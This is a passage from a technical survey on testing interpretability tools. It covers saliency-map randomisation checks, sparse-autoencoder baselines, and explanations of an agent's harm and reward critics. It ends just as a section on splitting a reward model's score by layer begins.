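The two standard tests come from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first one scrambles the weights:

1. Run the tool on the trained network and save the heatmap for each test image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and run the tool on the same images.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
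4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the saved ones.

A variant scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others intact, which shows which layers the heatmap depends on.

The second test randomly shuffles the training labels among the images. A new network of the same design then trains on this data until it gets more than 95% of its training examples right. It can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If the tool gives this network the same heatmaps as a network trained on the true labels, the heatmaps can't explain anything about how images relate to labels.

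Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. They calculated rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from most to least important, once with the signs of the attributions and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the maps, and the correlation between the directions of the edges in the maps. None of these measures was meant to detect a change in the overall size of the attributions, because rank correlation doesn't depend on size and the researchers rescaled the maps to run from −1 to 1.

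"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the weight test to a large photo classifier, whose weights it randomised in 17 stages, and to small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothes. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which works like a gradient but discards negative values on its way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

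Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The robot's formula shows how this can happen. With the slow lane trip as the baseline, the fast lane trip's harm logit has attributions of 5 for speed and 0 for the pavement. If random weights of −3 and 4 replace the original 5 and 5, the attributions become −3 and 0. Speed still ranks above the pavement if we ignore the signs, even though it now lowers the logit. The pavement gets zero under any weights because it has the same value in both trips. Similarly, a black pixel always gets zero when the baseline is black, so the shape of the image stays visible in the attributions whatever the network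 has learned.

The label test had similar results. Gradients changed substantially, but the maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation still showed the digit clearly enough to mislead someone who judged them by eye. Anyone who tests a harm or reward map should therefore keep the signs. The signs also distinguish evidence of danger from evidence of safety, which the robot's owner needs to know.

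### When a tool fails or passes for the wrong reason

A tool can fail the weight test because of the images used in it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network's heatmap may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a correct heatmap for the trained network will highlight it too. The two maps then match, even if the tool works perfectly.

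The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the random network's. Guided backpropagation also worked on pairs of photos in which only one photo determined the label.

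The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, so it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training but not how reliably it does so. As Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge, it doesn't challenge the principle that a tool can't explain a model if the tool's output doesn't depend on that model. They worry that a carefully run test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between tools.

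The choice of test images can create a difference between the results for harm and usefulness. Suppose the robot's test images each show one pedestrian on an otherwise empty pavement. The harm map may fail the randomisation test because the pedestrian is the only prominent object, while the reward map passes because it depends on the amount of free space. Images that show both a pedestrian and the customer's front door would be a fairer test, as long as the harm predictor relies on the pedestrian and the reward predictor relies on the door.

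Passing for the wrong reason is just as easy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a heatmap of pure noise gets close to the best possible score. For two maps $A$ and $B$, one of the factors in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Noise has zero covariance with anything on average. If each variance is 0.1 and $C_2$ is 0.001, the factor is about 0.005, which counts as an excellent result because low similarity means a pass. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, and this may be part of the reason they do so well.

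Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, blurring the patches that each tool ranked highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Over 1,000 photos, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the gradient methods, reversing the order from the weight test. Occlusion has its own problems, but the disagreement between the two tests is a good reason not to rank tools by their randomisation scores. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether scrambling the weights changes the explanation at all.

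Researchers still use the weight test largely in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier, found low similarity after scrambling the weights, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test doesn't establish that, because a noisy map would also have had low similarity.

### The closest experiments

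Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight test on agents similar to the robot's reward critic. They trained four agents, each on a different video game, to estimate the future reward of every possible action. They then used 1,000 game states per agent to test five tools that alter parts of the screen and measure the effect. Most of the tools depended on the agents' weights about as strongly as the best gradient methods do in image classifiers.

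One of the two exceptions was LIME, which did badly on the edge-based measure. This is probably because it always divides a given screen into the same blocks, whose borders look the same for any agent. LIME did well on two other similarity measures, so judging a tool by a single measure can fail it unfairly.

The other exception was Noise Sensitivity, which blurs part of the screen and adds up the squared changes in the estimates for all actions. Scrambling the output layer had little effect on its maps. When Huber and colleagues changed the formula to use only the chosen action's estimate, the maps depended much more on that layer.

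A tool that combined a harm logit and a reward in this way would have the same weakness. Removing speed from the fast pavement trip changes the robot's logit by 5 and its reward by 2, so the squared changes are 25 and 4. About 86% of the combined score would come from harm, and the owner could not see this from the heatmap, so it is safer to explain one output at a time.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied gradient and occlusion maps to learned reward functions, which estimate the reward of a single step. It ran no randomisation test, relying on the earlier finding that gradients pass such tests. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The gradient map suggested that the learned function used only the picture after the agent's move, although the true reward also depends on the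 picture before it. Tests with hand-made pictures then showed that the function had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible. This usually worked, because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

No randomisation test could have found this mistake, because the map was accurate and the reward function was wrong. The gradient map was also readable even though the reward, much like a collision cost, was a yes-or-no signal that was usually 0. However, the grid had only 11 × 11 squares, and nobody has shown that the same holds for camera images.

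Object detectors come closest to the two-output case because a single network produces both an object's class and the four coordinates of a box around it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) made separate maps for the class and for the coordinates, using three detectors and four tools. With one version of guided backpropagation, the maps for the Faster R-CNN detector failed the weight test for both kinds of output.

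The choice of detector made more difference than the choice of tool. On a scale of visible changes after scrambling, guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at a type of unit that EfficientDet lacks, so on EfficientDet it behaves like a plain gradient. If the robot's harm and reward predictors are separate networks with different designs, one might therefore pass the test and the other fail for reasons unrelated to harm.

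The evidence on the two kinds of output is thin. Padmanabhan and colleagues used 15 images for the weight test, calculated SSIM only for the class maps and judged the coordinate maps by eye. They write in their discussion that all the tools pass the weight test, while in their conclusion they write that only EfficientDet's explanations pass both tests. They also scrambled the layers from the top down without separating the class layers from the box layers. In the label test, they corrupted the class labels and the box coordinates together, so it is impossible to tell which labels each map depended on.

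### A procedure for two outputs

Suppose the robot's predictors share a stack of layers that turns the camera image into features. One output layer turns these features into a harm logit, and another turns them into a reward estimate. Engineers can randomise the shared layers and each output layer separately, checking both maps each time.

| Change | Harm map | Reward map |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the harm output layer | should change | should stay identical |
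| Scramble the reward output layer | should stay identical | should change |
| Scramble the shared body | should change | should change |
| Retrain with shuffled harm labels | should change | may change |
| Retrain with shuffled reward labels | may change | should change |

All the comparisons should use the same images, baselines and signed attributions. Each scrambling should be repeated with several sets of random weights of about the same size as the originals. Some tools sample at random, so their maps vary a little between runs even if the network doesn't change. For these tools, two maps count as "identical" if they differ no more than maps from two runs on the same network.

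**Scrambling one output layer.** The reward estimate doesn't use the harm output layer, so scrambling that layer should leave the reward map unchanged. If the reward map changes, the tool is mixing the two outputs or someone has set it to explain the wrong one. If the harm map stays the same, it can't be showing how the predictor turns features into a harm estimate, and may only show which parts of the image produce strong features in the body.

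A map normally changes only partly when the output weights are scrambled. Binder and colleagues explain that an input the body doesn't use can't affect any output, so a faithful tool gives it a score of zero before and after the scrambling. If the body doesn't use 90 of 100 image patches, those 90 zeros will make the two maps look alike. Leaving those patches out of the comparison helps. Features with large values also tend to stay influential under random output weights, so even the remaining patches may keep some of their pattern.

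Comparing the harm map with the reward map is also useful. If they look alike both before and after the two output layers are given random weights, they are probably both maps of the shared features, and the owner would be seeing nearly the same map for both predictions.

If scrambling the network's body changes an output but leaves its map much the same, the map reflects the image or the network's architecture, and the tool is useless for explaining that output. The engineers should first check that the output changed, because many networks have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network and found that its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should stay much the same in that case.

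To test whether the harm labels influence the reward explanation, engineers can shuffle those labels, retrain the network and compare its reward maps with the originals. Retraining changes the maps even if the labels are correct, because each run starts from different random weights, so the engineers also need to train several networks on the true labels from different starting points as a control. Suppose the reward maps of these control networks have an average correlation of 0.7 with each other. If the maps made after shuffling the harm labels also have a correlation of 0.7 with the originals, the harm labels had little influence on the reward explanation. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the harm labels probably helped to shape features that the reward estimate uses.

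Shuffling the reward labels could change the harm map a great deal, even though every harm label is still correct, because collisions are so rare that the shared body probably learns most of its features from reward. This effect may well be larger than the effect of shuffling the harm labels on the reward map.

### An easy pass when harm is rare

The label test needs extra care with rare harm. Suppose the robot has data from 10,000 trips, of which 100 ended in a collision. After the labels are shuffled, nothing in the camera image helps to predict a collision, and the best estimate for every trip is the base rate of 1%. A predictor that doesn't memorise its training data will therefore tend towards a constant logit of

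$$\ln\frac{100}{9{,}900} \approx -4.6.$$

The attributions for a constant output should all be zero. In practice, they will be small random numbers, because the retrained predictor picks up small weights from chance patterns in the shuffled data. Suppose the original predictor's logit attributions for the fast pavement trip are 5 for speed, 5 for the pavement and 0 for the colour of the parcel, and the retrained predictor's are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.15. Dividing each set by its largest value gives (1, 1, 0) for the original predictor and (1, −0.5, 0.75) for the retrained one. The correlation between these is −0.36, so the tool passes the test easily.

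But this pass means very little, because the second map is almost pure noise and nearly any map would differ from it. The original map might be correct, might show that the predictor relies on zebra crossings, or might also be noise. Noise is a real concern if 100 collisions were too few for the predictor to learn much.

The usual training target of more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels doesn't ensure that the robot's harm predictor memorises them, because it can reach 99% by classifying every trip as safe. Adebayo and colleagues used this target, but their classes were about equally common, so their networks had to memorise the labels to reach it. A better target for the harm predictor would be to recognise at least 95 of the 100 trips with a shuffled "collision" label while still classifying most of the others correctly.

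A reward predictor trained on shuffled rewards also tends towards a constant, the average reward. Engineers are more likely to notice this failure, because a constant explains none of the variation in a graded reward, whereas 99% accuracy on collisions looks like a success. The collision predictor's failure is easy to miss because collisions are rare and accuracy is the target, so the same problem would arise with a predictor of a rare, harmless bonus.

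Comparing the unscaled maps reveals the problem. The absolute values of the original attributions sum to 10, and those of the new ones sum to 0.45. The shuffled predictor's output is nearly constant, so there is almost nothing to explain, and the difference in pattern is weak evidence about the tool. The sizes can also expose a bad tool, because attributions totalling 10 for a nearly constant predictor must come from something other than the predictor.

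In the label test of Padmanabhan and colleagues, the largest values in the two networks' maps differed by about 13 orders of magnitude before rescaling, a difference that isn't visible in the rescaled pictures. Saturation could cause part of such a gap, so it is safer to compare maps of the harm logit than maps of the probability. Each map should also be compared with its own original, since a logit and a reward have different units.

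The control networks help here too. If harm maps from different networks trained on the true labels have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.1 with the shuffled network's maps, the maps clearly depend on the true labels. If both correlations are 0.1, the harm maps aren't repeatable, and the test can't distinguish a good tool from a random number generator. The simulations by Caraker and colleagues suggest that the second result is more likely for a harm predictor with few positive examples.

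### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The same idea applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations down into features that people can try to name. Researchers can randomise either the model or the SAE.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had another language model describe each feature. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise the words that activate the feature.

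In many settings, the trained and random models scored similarly. Their curves overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was wider for smaller ones. A control that gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers scored close to chance. A random model seems to preserve enough information about which word it is processing for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe.

The features themselves were different, though. Those from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific words, such as "trainers" or "papers", while trained models also had features for broader ideas such as economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

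$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word $k$. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 1.39. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

This could make features for harm look more convincing than features for usefulness. A feature that responds only to the word "bomb" is easy to label as "weapons", but it could also appear in a random model that has learned nothing about danger. Fewer words clearly signal helpfulness, so a random model would probably contain fewer features that seem to represent it. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could search for both kinds of feature in a trained model and in a scrambled copy.

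Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. In their closest baseline, the decoder's directions started at random and had to stay close to where they started (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features each.

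| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline is less random than it sounds, because the encoder was free to learn and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a newly learned component of 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). SAEs with completely fixed random parts usually did worse, reproducing only 0.58 of the variation with a fixed decoder and 0.60 with a fixed encoder. But on the concept test, the SAE with a fixed decoder matched the fully trained SAE at one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70.

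Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the number of features can inflate the concept scores, which is a particular danger if harmful examples are scarce. Suppose 73,728 features each respond at random to half of all texts. With 8 harmful and 8 harmless texts, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible response patterns, so on average about one feature would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Real SAE features are active much less often, which changes the odds, but searching so many candidates will always favour features that match by chance. A researcher who picks a "harm feature" this way should test it on fresh examples and repeat the whole search with a random baseline. The same applies to a "helpfulness feature", although helpfulness examples are usually easier to collect.

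## Explaining an agent's risk and reward estimates

Before tracing either estimate back to pixels or features, the robot's owner can simply look at both numbers for each action. This needs no attribution tool, and it often explains why the robot preferred one route to another. With a harm weight of 50, the pavement and the lane from the robot's first delivery compare like this:

| | Pavement | Lane | Pavement minus lane |
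|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Estimated collision cost | 0.05 | 0.01 | +0.04 |
| Weighted cost, as a penalty | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Score | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2 |

The robot takes the pavement because 4 extra points of reward outweigh 2 extra points of weighted risk.

### Splitting the reward into reasons

The table is a small example of reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) turned into a method of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Their agents receive the reward in named parts, such as a fuel cost and a crash penalty, and learn a separate estimate $Q_c$ for each part $c$. The parts add up to the overall estimate, so the preference for action $a_1$ over $a_2$ in state $s$ splits into one difference per part:

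$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

This list becomes hard to read when it has many parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a "minimal sufficient explanation", which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action. It also contains the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. For example, the pavement's 4 extra points might consist of 3 for saving time and 1 for saving battery power. Saving time alone outweighs the 2 points of risk, so the explanation leaves out battery power and states that the pavement is faster but riskier.

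The reward and harm estimates have to be based on the same future behaviour, or the explanation will be wrong. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each estimate as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that estimate alone. Suppose the pavement leads to a road. Crossing at once has a reward of 5 and a collision harm of 0.04, while waiting has a reward of 3 and a harm of 0.01. With a harm weight of 50, crossing scores 3 and waiting scores 2.5, so the robot will cross. Under HRA, the reward estimate would be based on crossing and the harm estimate on waiting. The owner would then see a reward of 5 next to a harm of 0.01, a combination that the robot cannot achieve.

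Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every part with the action that has the best total score:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. They proved that the version with a table of values converges to the correct estimate for each part. In a small grid world where they could calculate the true values, their method's error fell almost to zero while HRA's stayed large. The HRA agent stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its estimate for gold assumed that it would go and fetch some gold later.

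The separate estimates also showed that the crash penalty had little influence on agents that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Even close to the landing pad, their choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which developers add to speed up training. These included rewards for approaching the pad and penalties for flying fast. But slow flight also prevents crashes, so the agents may have learned to avoid danger through the speed penalty. A small harm estimate doesn't show that an agent ignores harm if another part of the reward covers the same danger.

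Harm estimates also allow a simple error check, because their correct sign is known in advance. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA gave large positive values to penalties that can never be positive, and traced this to small errors early in training that later updates amplified. Similarly, if the robot's risk critic outputs a negative collision cost, its engineers know that something is wrong. The check doesn't work for rewards that can be either positive or negative.

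### Critics trained after the fact

Reward decomposition can explain harm only if the harm is part of the reward. Many agents instead have a separate safety constraint, or a separate safety policy that can take over from the task policy. xSRL, which Shefin and colleagues designed for agents that are already trained, therefore fits separate risk and task critics to a record of the agent's states, actions, rewards and costs.

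The risk critic learns by comparing its estimate for one step with the cost of that step plus its discounted estimate for the next. The printed formula omits the cost, which must be a misprint, because a critic could then reach zero error by giving every action the same value. The task critic learns from reward in the same way, but many agents already have a reward critic, which xSRL can use directly. The explanation of usefulness may then use the agent's own estimate, while the explanation of harm relies on a new network that was not used in the agent's training.

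The two critics can also have different discount factors, so their estimates may cover different periods. If the factor is 0.8 for risk and 0.99 for reward, a collision ten steps ahead counts at 11% of its full weight and a delivery equally far ahead counts at 90%. Anyone who shows the two estimates side by side should state both factors.

xSRL summarises the agent's behaviour in a graph, because a table for every state would be far too long. It groups similar states and labels each group with a short English description built from user-supplied terms. Arrows between the groups show the agent's actions and how often each one leads from one group to another. Each group also shows the average risk and task estimates of its states. If the agent has a separate safety policy, each arrow is labelled "task decision" or "safety decision", depending on which policy chose most of the actions in that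 group.

### How closely the graph matched the critics

Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs on agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They ran each agent for about 2,000 time steps and compared the graph's averages with the critics' values for individual states. They report the typical difference as a percentage (normalised root mean squared error).

| Agent | Risk error | Task error | Actions predicted correctly |
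|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.5% | 30.4% | 63.4% |
| Original agent under attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| With the AdvExRL safety policy | 33.2% | 32.6% | 34.25% |
| With the RRL-MF safety policy | 48.4% | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| Trained with SQRL | 62.8% | 25.6% | 32.4% |

The risk error is larger in every row. Shefin and colleagues say in their introduction that this error is below 33.5%, but only the agent with AdvExRL meets that figure here.

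The gap ranges from 0.6 percentage points with AdvExRL to 37.2 with SQRL. AdvExRL adds a safety policy trained to behave as differently as possible from a policy that causes violations, while SQRL learns the task and safety together. Shefin and colleagues conclude that a separate safety policy makes risk easier to explain. But RRL-MF also has one, and its gap is 21 points. They suggest this is because it learned from expert demonstrations that covered too few risky situations. If so, a separate safety policy helps only if it is trained well.

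The attack also narrowed the gap, from 14.1 points to 3.9, but mostly because the task error rose. The risk error hardly changed.

These figures are weak evidence that risk is harder to explain in general. Four of the five rows involve the same original agent, so they are not five independent experiments. More importantly, the errors measure how well an average over a group of states matches the values for single states, not how well any tool attributes a risk estimate to inputs such as pedestrians or speed.

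Averaging alone could produce a gap like this. Consider a group of ten similar states, one with a risk of 1 and nine with a risk of 0. The graph shows 0.1 for all of them, which is 0.9 too low for the dangerous state and 0.1 too high for the rest. The root mean squared error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2}{10}} = 0.3,$$

or 30% of the range of possible risks. The rewards in the same group might be 5.0, 5.1 and so on up to 5.9, because a small step usually changes the distance to the goal only slightly. The error of their average is 0.29, which is only 3% of the range if rewards run from 0 to 10. Risk loses more in the averaging because one step can be the difference between passing a wall and hitting it.

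The percentage error also depends on whether the error is divided by the range or by the average risk. If one state in a hundred is dangerous, the error falls to 10% of the range but rises from three times the average risk to about ten times. Rarer harm can therefore make the percentage better or worse, even though the estimate for the dangerous state gets worse in both cases. A real critic's values are smoother than in this example, because it also gives higher risk estimates to states shortly before a collision. Showing the highest risk in each group next to the average would still help. For the group of ten, the owner would see the highest risk of 1 as well as the average of 0.1.

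Even a perfect match with the critic wouldn't show that the critic is right about the danger. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) offers an independent measure. It defines the "true criticality" of a moment as the expected loss of reward if the agent takes $n$ random actions starting at that moment, which it measures by simulation. It then uses a faster estimate to calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the game *Beamrider*, 47% of an agent's losses happened at the moments with the lowest 5% of safety margins.

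But criticality differs from the risk critic's estimate. A robot that drives carefully along a canal has a low collision risk under its normal policy but a high criticality, because a few random moves would put it in the water. Criticality also counts harm only if it reduces the reward. To check a risk critic directly, engineers would have to run the normal policy many times from the same state and count the collisions.

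### What people learned from the explanations

Shefin and colleagues divided the 270 people in their user study into nine groups of 30. Each group was assigned one of the three protected agents and saw one of three kinds of explanation: the two estimates at particular moments, a graph without estimates, or the combined xSRL graph. The participants watched videos of the agent with and without its protection, then answered questions about its behaviour.

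| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48% | 69% |
| Graph only | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% |

Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unsafe agents and raised correct answers for the safe agents from 199 to 209 out of 270, an increase that could easily be chance. Most of the improvement over the estimates alone therefore came from the graph, which shows where the agent's actions lead.

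People found safe agents easier to understand than unsafe ones with all three kinds of explanation. Shefin and colleagues suggest this is because people could see a safe agent's risk rise and then fall after it acted, whereas an unsafe agent's risk stayed high. This comparison between agents can't show whether people understand risk estimates less well than reward estimates, because no question tested the two separately.

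Low error didn't always lead to good understanding either. When participants picked the safer of two agents from the estimates alone, only 12 of 30 chose correctly with AdvExRL, which had the lowest risk error, while 28 of 30 did with RRL-MF. Adding the graph raised the AdvExRL figure to 21, but 25 chose correctly with the graph alone.

### From the two estimates to the inputs

The robot's owner may still want to know why the risk estimate for the pavement is 0.05. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish between attributions that explain an agent's behaviour, its predictions, and the outcomes it achieves. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), points out that Shapley values for a critic explain only the critic's prediction, because they don't account for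 how a missing input would change what the agent does.

The same information can raise the predicted risk of harm and lower the actual risk, so its attributions for the two can have opposite signs. Telling the critic that pedestrians are nearby might raise its risk estimate from 0.01 to 0.05, so the pedestrians contribute +0.04 to the predicted risk. But if the robot couldn't see them, it would stop steering around them, and the actual risk might rise from 0.05 to 0.30. Seeing the pedestrians therefore contributes −0.25 to the actual risk. This reversal is probably less common for reward. For example, seeing the customer's front door raises the predicted reward and also helps the robot earn it.

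Shapley values and integrated gradients are both additive across critics, so engineers can calculate attributions for the combined score from the separate ones, but they can't recover the separate attributions from the combined ones. For example, if a crowded pavement adds 2 to the reward and 0.04 to the collision cost, a harm weight of 50 makes its attribution for the combined score zero. An owner who saw only the combined attribution would think that the crowd didn't matter, although it strongly affected both estimates.

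No published work seems to compare input attributions for the risk critic and the reward critic of the same agent. Recent methods mostly explain a single value. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) calculate attributions from a reward critic and use them to guide training. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers expected reward, and the library *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) applies SHAP to one value per action. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes an agent suitable for this comparison, which controls power grids and has a reward critic and a safety critic on top of a shared network.

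*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent experiment. It compared three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, and measured which parts of the scene each agent attended to. The "basic" agent received only penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The "minimal" agent was also rewarded for following its route. The "complete" agent had further terms for comfort and speed limits, and a graded penalty for getting close to a collision.

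The share of attention on the planned route was 7.1% for the basic agent, 33.5% for the minimal agent and 16.4% for the complete agent. The basic agent's figure comes from only three drives. The complete agent gave 5.6% of its attention to other road users, compared with 4.2% for the minimal agent, and often attended to them even when there was no immediate danger. The graded penalty is the most likely reason, but the complete agent's reward also differed in two other ways. If the penalty was responsible, it may have been because it gave frequent feedback, whereas collisions are rare. A frequent, graded bonus unrelated to safety might shift attention just as much.

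Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights may not show what caused a decision, but their results suggest that pooling data can hide a correlation. The correlation between collision risk and attention to other road users was only 0.09 across every moment of the complete agent's 50 drives, but it averaged 0.29 when they calculated it separately for each of the 31 drives in which the risk varied substantially. A risk map tested mostly on uneventful trips could likewise look unrelated to danger.

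### Testing a map by changing the scene

A robot's owner who sees a pedestrian highlighted on a heatmap may conclude that the robot slowed down because it recognised a danger. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers often draw such conclusions without testing them. In 11 papers about reinforcement learning, they found 46 claims based on heatmaps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

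Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests on agents trained to play two Atari games. They changed the state of the game rather than blurring or masking pixels. After each change, such as moving an object, the game drew a normal picture. They repeated the tests with three kinds of heatmap.

Two of the tests concerned how an agent gains reward. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, the heatmap highlighted a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim for it. If the agent was aiming for the gap, the highlight should have moved with it when Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, but it didn't. In *Amidar*, a maze game, the heatmap highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score in different ways harmed the agent's play to very different degrees, but the highlighting stayed much the same.

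The remaining test concerned danger from enemies in *Amidar*, which seemed to be brighter on the heatmap when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, however, there was no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations between distance and brightness were between −0.07 and 0.04 for all five enemies. These results show that brightness was poor evidence of how the agent responded to an enemy's distance, but they don't show that the agent ignored enemies.

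The explanations failed for both reward and danger, so these tests give no reason to trust one kind of heatmap more than the other. The tests also didn't involve a separate risk critic. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to suggest explanations, which researchers then have to test.

Later work found that some explanations pass such a test. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the heatmap values for each object over many frames. In *Breakout*, the bricks received about 60% of the total for agents trained with two common algorithms, and about 20% for agents trained with two others. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the first group collapsed while those of the second stayed about the same. Three other heatmap methods also showed the difference in reliance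 on the bricks.

This supports a narrower use of heatmaps than the one Atrey and colleagues criticised. Totals over many frames can show which objects an agent depends on, even if the map for a single frame doesn't reveal why it chose an action. In another experiment, agents played a version of *Pong* with a second ball that earned them nothing. The heatmaps showed some attention on that ball, and in a separate test the agents sometimes went after it. An input can therefore affect an agent's actions without being useful to it, so the objects highlighted in a reward map don't necessarily earn reward.

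Engineers could test the robot in a simulator by placing a pedestrian at several distances and leaving everything else unchanged. If the risk map highlights the pedestrian because the robot has learned to treat pedestrians as a danger, the risk estimate should rise as the pedestrian gets closer, and the robot should slow down or steer away. Engineers could test the reward map the same way by moving the customer's front door. Recording both estimates each time would also show whether the pedestrian changes the expected reward, for instance by forcing the robot to take a longer route.

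## Tracing helpfulness and safety scores inside reward models

The robot's critics produce one number for risk and another for reward. A chatbot's reward model often gives an answer only one score, so a low score may mean the answer is dangerous, useless or both. To find out which, researchers can look for the parts of the network that produce the score, or edit the answer and see how the score changes. Only a few studies have applied the same method to both safety and helpfulness.

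### Splitting a score by layer

Most reward models are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. Each part adds its output to the token's list.

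After the last of its $L$ layers, the reward model takes the final token's list, $h$, and turns it into a score using learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$r = w^\top h + b.$$

Because each part only adds to the list, $h$ is the sum of the token's starting values $h_0$, the attention outputs $a_\ell$ and the MLP outputs $m_\ell$. Multiplying out gives

$$r = b + w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\right).$$

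A network with 32 layers therefore has 64 contributions from its parts, all in the same units as the score. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels the constant, so the difference between the scores is the sum of the differences between their corresponding contributions.

Most models rescale $h$ before applying $w$, typically by dividing it by its overall size $s$. The split is still exact if every contribution is divided by the same $s$. But $s$ depends on the output of every layer, so removing one contribution changes the scale of all the others.

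### Why a contribution is not a cause

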